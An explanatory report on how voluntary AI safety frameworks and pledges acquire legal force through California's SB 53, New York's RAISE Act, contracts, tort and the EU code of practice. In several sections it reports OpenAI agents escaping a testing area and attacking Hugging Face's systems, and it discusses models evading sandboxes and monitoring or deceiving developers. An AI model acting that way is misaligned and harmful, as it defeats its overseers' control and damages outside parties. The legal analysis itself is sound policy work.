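# How voluntary AI safety frameworks acquire legal force through courts and contracts

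## The voluntary documents and the law that can reach them

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models and what the companies will do to contain them. Most of these documents are voluntary, meaning that no law required them and no regulator approved the wording. They can still become relevant in court. A state can pass a law that holds a company to its own published policy, or a customer can write that policy into a contract. A person harmed by a model can offer the policy as evidence of what a careful company would have done. How well any of this works depends on the kind of document and its wording.

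A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. Typical risks are that a model helps someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. It also found that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements, as California did with SB 53.

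A code of practice is a set of industry-wide commitments that companies choose to sign, such as the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a developer's published description of how its models should behave. A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which the developer usually publishes with a new model. Joint pledges are short texts that several companies sign together, often at a government's invitation.

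For a lawyer, a system card differs from the other documents because it mostly reports past events. If a company writes that it ran a test and it did not, the statement is false on the day of publication. A framework or a pledge is mostly about the future, so its phrasing matters a great deal. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised that if a model reached the capability level the company labels "High", OpenAI would not deploy it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An outsider can check parts of that promise because it specifies a trigger, an action and a point in time, although "sufficiently" leaves the company considerable discretion. By contrast, the signatories of a September 2026 pledge wished to "build a positive future for the American people and the world", as Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants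 Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it. No event could prove that aspiration untrue. Courts call such language puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for anyone to rely on, and do not treat it as a false statement.

### The pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The signatories undertook to:

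- attack their own models in search of faults, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- mark AI-generated content
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- put AI to work on large social problems.

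The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) contains both specific and vague commitments. Companies promised tools to determine whether a piece of audio or video came from their own system, except for the default voices of AI assistants. They also committed, more vaguely, to "empowering trust and safety teams". The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations covering the same subjects took effect.

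The next pledge was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The second promise is about as firm as a voluntary one can be, except that the companies choose the thresholds. According to an article on Nordot at the time, letting organisations "determine their own thresholds for risk" might work less well than setting them at a higher level.

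On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page text at the White House, two months after OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing area and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls the text the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Stan reports that Zuckerberg had circulated the draft. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

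Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and that ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problem.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
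4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of all these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The agreement carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Asked in effect who would deal with misuse of the models, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).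 The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so it has the most obvious interest in a company that breaks its public promises.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem anyway. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done. That is a good answer for injury claims, which require an injury. It is weaker for deception law, because a regulator can act on a misleading statement before anyone is hurt, and weaker still where a legislature has made the published policy itself compulsory.

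The accord had no timetable until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Nobody can sue to make a company hire an auditor by 31 December merely because it said it would. The dates still matter legally in a small way, because a company that announces in January that it has hired an auditor when it has not will have made a plainly false statement of fact.

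### Did companies keep the earlier promises?

The best evidence on this comes from a study of the 2023 pledge by Wang and colleagues. They broke its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on them. They used only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not or if the search found no relevant documents.

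The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers, all at 60% or more, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores do not measure how many promises were broken. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, so a company may have kept its word in private. Silence about security is the easiest to excuse, since firms have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves, and some signatories largely do not develop their own models. The scores also do not show whether the pledge led companies to do anything they would not have done anyway.

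The study does establish that the 2023 text is hard to apply. Wang and colleagues had to build their own criteria because the commitments, as written, gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. A judge would face the same difficulty, and so would a claimant, who has to prove a breach. The company usually holds any proof. A claimant can get it through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, but only if the claim is strong enough to reach that stage.

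### Why a public pledge is not a contract

Normally nobody can sue for breach of contract when a company breaks a signed voluntary commitment. In American and English law, a contract requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in return for what the other gives or promises. It also requires a promisee, an identifiable person to whom the company owes performance. A framework on a company's website has neither, because the public gave and promised nothing in return for it and is not a party that can demand performance in court.

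A promise to the public can be legally binding. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case of 1893, the maker of a supposed influenza remedy advertised £100 for anyone who used it as directed and still caught the disease. The advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious. Louisa Carlill bought the device, used it and fell ill. The Court of Appeal ruled for her because the company had made an offer and she had accepted it by doing what the advertisement described. Safety frameworks lack this structure because the companies that publish them do not invite readers to do anything or offer a reward for doing it.

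The Joint Commitment looks more like a contract because it has signatures, including the President's. But its four layers impose duties only on the companies, not on the government. One could argue that the exchange was among the companies, each promising because the others did. That argument would still have to overcome the words "voluntary" and "morally binding", which suggest that none of the signatories meant to create legal obligations. An outsider seeking to enforce the commitment would also have to show that the signatories intended to give such outsiders that right.

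American courts sometimes enforce a promise even when nothing was given in exchange, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The party that made the promise must have had reason to expect that someone would rely on it, that person must in fact have relied on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. A business that chose a model because of one specific safeguard in the developer's framework might have the beginnings of such a case, but someone who merely read the framework and felt reassured does not. Developers also keep the power to rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic has done with its policy, which makes it hard to claim that relying on them was reasonable.

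### Statute, contract, tort and misrepresentation

So the documents need help from some other part of the law, and four basic ideas are enough to follow how they get it.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds a company whether or not the company agrees. The statute sets out who may enforce it, often only a public official such as a state attorney general, and what a court may order. The usual remedies are civil penalties, which go to the state, and injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it.

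A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. The parties can sue on it, and so can a third person they intended to benefit. Courts usually award damages, which are enough money to put the claimant in the position they would have been in if the contract had been performed. They order actual performance only in special cases. A contract can make an outside document, such as a safety framework, part of its terms by naming it, which is called incorporation by reference.

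Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on any agreement. The most familiar is negligence. The injured person, or the family after a death, sues and must generally prove that the defendant's conduct or product caused the injury. Damages compensate for the loss, and a US court may add punitive damages for very bad conduct.

A misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement that someone relies on to their loss. That person can claim damages or ask the court to undo the transaction. A broken promise is not automatically a misrepresentation, because the company may have meant it and changed its mind later. But if the company never intended to keep the promise, it misstated its intention at the time, and that can count as fraud. Legislatures have added broader versions of this idea to protect consumers and investors, and public agencies enforce them.

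The stage a case has reached also matters. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the claimant's untested allegations and doesn't establish that they are true. Duball reports, for example, that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a breach of California's computer-access law.

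Defendants often ask the court to dismiss a complaint at the outset. The judge then assumes that the facts alleged in it are true and decides only whether the law would give a remedy if they were. A claimant who wins this ruling on the pleadings can continue with the case but has not yet proved anything. Many cases then end in a settlement, in which the defendant may pay a large sum without admitting fault or having a court decide who was right. Only a judgment, after a trial or on facts that neither side can seriously dispute, decides what happened and who owes what, and the loser may still appeal.

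The main routes from a voluntary document to a legal consequence are these. More than one can apply to the same sentence.

| Route | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes on AI developers | Breach of a legal duty, such as a duty to publish a framework and follow it | Attorneys general in US states; the European Commission in the EU | Penalties, fines, orders to comply |
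| Consumer deception law | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices | FTC, attorneys general, consumers under some state laws | Injunctions, refunds, penalties |
| Securities law | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission, investors | Damages, penalties |
| Negligence | Careless conduct that causes injury | The injured person or the family | Damages |
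| Product liability | A defective design or inadequate warning that causes injury | The injured person or the family | Damages |
| Private contract | Breach of a term, including one from an incorporated document | The other party | Damages, termination, occasionally an order to perform |
| Government procurement | Breach of a contract term, or a false claim for payment | The purchasing agency, the Department of Justice, whistleblowers | Termination, repayment, multiplied damages, exclusion from future contracts |

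## State laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

A public pledge becomes enforceable when a legislature requires the company to keep it. California was the first state to do this, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank AEI.

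### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each new model and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets civil penalties only for large developers.

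Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

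A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for these risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights and the risks of models the company uses only internally.

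The company must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, with each new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, their results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. Outsiders can then compare what the company promised with what it reports having done.

The company can change its framework at any time and must review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this wording, a company can adopt a change up to 30 days before publishing it, so outsiders cannot always tell which version applied on the day of a release.

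SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but unreasonable statement can therefore still break the law. The exception covers only statements, so a company that fails to follow its framework has no explicit defence that it sincerely believed it was doing so.

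Companies may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. A company can incur a penalty by failing to publish a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report a serious incident or failing to comply with its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a company that omits one promised safeguard for six months has committed one violation or many. A $1 million penalty is small for these companies, at 0.2% of the revenue that makes a developer "large".

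Earlier drafts of the Act were tougher. Late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The version a State Assembly committee analysed in July 2025 would have required annual independent audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own protocols, but the final Act requires no audits. The Attorney General has to rely on published documents, his own investigations and reports from employees, whom the Act protects against retaliation.

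### The company writes the rule and the state enforces it

SB 53 lets AI companies choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, in an interview quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Most safety laws instead set a standard from outside. A building code, for example, fixes the load that a floor must bear, and an inspector checks the floor against that number.

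American food-safety rules similarly require seafood processors to write a plan for the hazards in their own plants and then follow it. But regulators can find a plan inadequate if it fails to control those hazards, while SB 53 gives no official the power to reject an AI framework as too weak if it covers the ten subjects.

This approach spared legislators from specifying how to test a model for bioweapons risk, which is hard to do in a statute when the methods keep changing. It also leaves the Attorney General with less to prove than most claimants. He has to prove what the framework required and that the company did not do it, but not that the model was dangerous or that anybody suffered harm or relied on the framework. That is easy if the framework is clear, but the framework in the first public dispute under the Act was unclear.

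### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, describes the first model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The model, which writes software, passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. In simulated attacks on computer networks, for example, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but could not rule it out. Although the rating was precautionary, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

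OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists those safeguards in a table. In the row for High cyber capability, one entry is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, and the entry contains no exception. Safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own, for example by deceiving the people who run it, rather than to stop a criminal from misusing it.

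According to the risk column, a model with hacking skills could be dangerous inside OpenAI because it might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that the company uses to contain its models. But the column describes this risk as coming from hacking skills combined with a "Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

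Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in a note in the system card, explaining that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It believed the model lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

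The two sides disagree much less about what OpenAI did. In the same system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored internal use after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, where its framework requires it to show that its protections are good enough. It also wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

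So the case turns on how to read the table. At least three readings are possible.

| Reading of the framework | What OpenAI had to do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards column stands on its own | Have misalignment safeguards for any large-scale internal use of a High cyber model | OpenAI's admissions come close to conceding a breach |
| The risk column limits the safeguards column | Have them only if the model also had long-range autonomy | The result depends on whether the substitute tests were good enough |
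| Lack of autonomy is itself an acceptable safeguard | Show the lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report | The result depends on whether OpenAI made that showing |

The third reading comes from another part of the framework, which lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This supports OpenAI's substantive position, because a model that cannot act alone needs less containment. But it also suggests that OpenAI should have shown through its safeguards process that the model lacked this capability, rather than treating the requirement as inapplicable.

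There is a good argument for OpenAI's reading. The column heading refers to "risk-specific" safeguards, and the only risk in the neighbouring cell that a misaligned model would pose is the one that depends on autonomy. But a separate table on long-range autonomy already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has High capability in any tracked area. If OpenAI is right, the disputed entry adds very little, and lawyers usually avoid readings that make words redundant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, had already noted the uncertainty when the cyber row appeared in April 2025, ten months before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the row "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

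The wording supports The Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's, but that may not be enough for a penalty. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI. OpenAI could respond that courts are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking a rule that gave no fair warning, although that argument is weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself. SB 53 requires courts to construe the Act liberally but gives no guidance on interpreting a company's framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation of a framework under the Act "remains legally unclear".

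The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its known actions since then have centred on the summer's hacking incidents. In August Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026) and had stonewalled state investigations (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). These actions have not yet produced a ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex.

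The Hugging Face attack revived the argument. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) connects the attack with the same misalignment safeguards. OpenAI was testing the escaped models internally in July, so their behaviour does not prove what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it does show that the danger described in the risk column was real.

### The missing risk tiers

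A second allegation is based on a clearer promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy document that SB 53 requires. The Preparedness Framework had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to SB 53's thresholds. It also commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

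OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found no tiers in any of the three system cards. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices match legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control.

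OpenAI would find it harder to blame ambiguity here. If it never assigned the tiers, it did not do what its framework describes. If it assigned them privately, the problem is instead with its transparency reports, which must summarise assessments made under the framework and their results. OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness Framework assessments were the relevant ones, but it would then have to explain why it published a different scheme in May. No court has tested this allegation either.

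### Can a company escape by promising very little?

The obvious weakness of SB 53 is that a company can avoid breaking its promises by making vague ones. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' existing frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its promise.

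*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that OpenAI's document guarantees no practices for reducing risk. That seems too strong, because the disputed cyber entry uses the word "require" without qualification. But the framework does give OpenAI several ways to avoid its commitments. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the competitor. A company that uses such a clause according to its terms is still complying with its framework.

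SB 53 does discourage vagueness somewhat. A framework must cover all ten subjects, so a company cannot leave out internal use or outside assessment, though it can describe a feeble approach to each subject and still satisfy the Act. A company that materially weakens its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and this rule addresses that problem, but the Act does not require the justification to be convincing.

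The ban on misleading statements is probably more useful. It covers whatever a company tells people about managing catastrophic risk, including in interviews and blog posts, so a developer with a weak framework cannot safely advertise itself as strict. Comparison with competitors adds some pressure. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting its peers' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A company that promises less therefore cannot easily claim that doing more is impossible.

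Companies wrote most of the scored documents before SB 53 took effect, so the scores cannot show whether the law has made frameworks weaker or stronger. OpenAI's conduct since then offers evidence for both. Its May 2026 framework has lower harm thresholds than the old one and covers loss of control, which suggests that the law prompted firmer commitments. But OpenAI also announced in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that future versions of the Preparedness Framework would spell out its narrower reading.

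The objection is largely right about safety, but wrong if it means that the law does nothing. SB 53 can punish a company for ignoring its published rules or lying about them, though it cannot ensure that the rules are good. Johnston, who wants the law enforced, described its requirements as low, since a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. Stricter requirements would take minimum safeguards in the statute, or an official with power to reject a framework.

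### OpenAI's request to extend the law

The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap because it fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most kinds of incident must involve death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The remaining kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The duty to publish a transparency report did not apply either, because it begins when a company makes a model available to others, and access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count.

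The duty to comply with a framework also covers internal use, because the framework must address it. If OpenAI's framework included a specific promise about containing models during testing, breaking that promise would be a violation.

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI said that California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to cover frontier models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could defeat an outsider's security controls and expose the outsider's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout model development. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has called the law's narrower scope a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first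 rogue AI hacks*).

OpenAI (2025) had taken a different position a year earlier, when it wrote to ask California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The Legislature accepted a much smaller version. A state office may designate federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's, which developers may then follow instead.

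The 2026 request came ten days before the legislative session ended, which left little time to pass a bill. No amendment appears to have become law by early December.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Judges would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, regardless of what the developer's own framework allowed. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

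Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and removed that prohibition. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there are no enforcement cases yet.

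New York's higher penalty for repeat violations matters for a company that releases several models a year. If a court found that the company had ignored the same part of its framework at each release, New York could seek a larger penalty for each violation after the first, whereas California's maximum would stay the same.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (displaces) it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a federal agency could set aside part of the Act for one company without new legislation.

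In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a law such as SB 53 conflicts with existing federal law or with the Constitution, for example by unduly burdening trade between states.

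The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has tried another approach, opening an inquiry into whether state AI laws obstruct telecommunications. It relies on a 1996 statute that stops states from prohibiting anyone from providing a telecommunications service. A group of state attorneys general objected that the notice was too vague to support any action and that the FCC lacked the necessary authority, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. The theory looks weak against SB 53 in particular, because requiring an AI developer to publish and follow a safety framework does not prevent anyone from running a telephone network.

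A federal statute is the more serious threat to the state laws, and some developers would welcome national rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation in September 2026, Forlini reports. If Congress passed a national standard, whether states could keep enforcing their own would depend on its wording. No such statute appears to be in force as of early December 2026, and SB 53 still binds the companies it covers.

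## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies, whereas California holds them to promises they wrote themselves. A company can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how it meets the Act's duties. One that refuses to sign has the same duties but must prove compliance some other way.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

The duties fall on "providers" of general-purpose AI models. A provider is a company, wherever it is based, that develops such a model or has one developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

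Article 53 mostly requires documentation. A provider must keep technical records for the regulator, inform the businesses that build on its model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must:

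- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The code supplies much of the detail that Article 55 leaves out about which tests a company should run, how much risk may remain and how many days count as undue delay.

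These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What a company takes on by signing

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security to Article 55.

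Stelling and colleagues note that the safety chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework that meets set criteria and to supply it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The framework must deal with four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's May 2026 framework uses almost the same four categories, and its risk tiers also resemble a requirement of the code. The tiers that the Midas Project could not find in OpenAI's system cards may therefore matter under the code too, although OpenAI could have given them to the AI Office in a confidential report.

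The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Other commitments are less precise. Commitment 8, covered in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk. A signatory must assign four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An inspector can check whether somebody holds each role, but would struggle to prove that a culture is unhealthy.

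Signatories still choose their own risk tiers, so the code shares some of SB 53's weakness. But Article 55 applies independently of the code, so the Commission can conclude that a company followed its framework fully and still failed to mitigate a systemic risk, which California's Attorney General cannot do.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A copy of the list from April had 28 names. By September, eight small organisations were no longer on it and one had joined, but all the large developers remained. Google signed while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

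xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", The Decoder reports. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If the code does go beyond the Act, a company could skip some of the code's measures without breaking the law. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either, and do not appear to have given public reasons.

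### Reliance, presumption and general validity

People often describe the code as "approved" or say that signing it makes a company compliant. Both descriptions blur three legal effects.

| Effect | Where it comes from | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a code | Articles 53 and 55 | Lets a provider use the code to demonstrate compliance | Available |
| Presumption of conformity | A European harmonised standard | Treats a provider that meets the standard as compliant with the duties the standard covers | No standard for these duties appears to exist yet |
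| General validity | A Commission implementing act under the old Article 56(6) | Formal approval of a code for the whole Union | Abolished in July 2026 |

Of these, the code offers only reliance. A signatory can cite the code's measures as its method of meeting Article 55 and show that it carried them out, but the Commission still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

Providers may rely on the code only "until a harmonised standard is published", according to the text of Article 55 of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If one covered Article 55, a company that met it would be presumed to comply, and the Commission would have to show otherwise.

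General validity is the most obscure of the three. European Commission guidance on a separate code, for labelling AI-generated content, distinguishes it from an adequacy assessment, in which officials check whether a code covers the legal duties and publish their opinion. General validity required the Commission to adopt an implementing act, a binding legal measure that representatives of the member states first examine. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the general-purpose code adequate, but the Commission appears never to have given it general validity.

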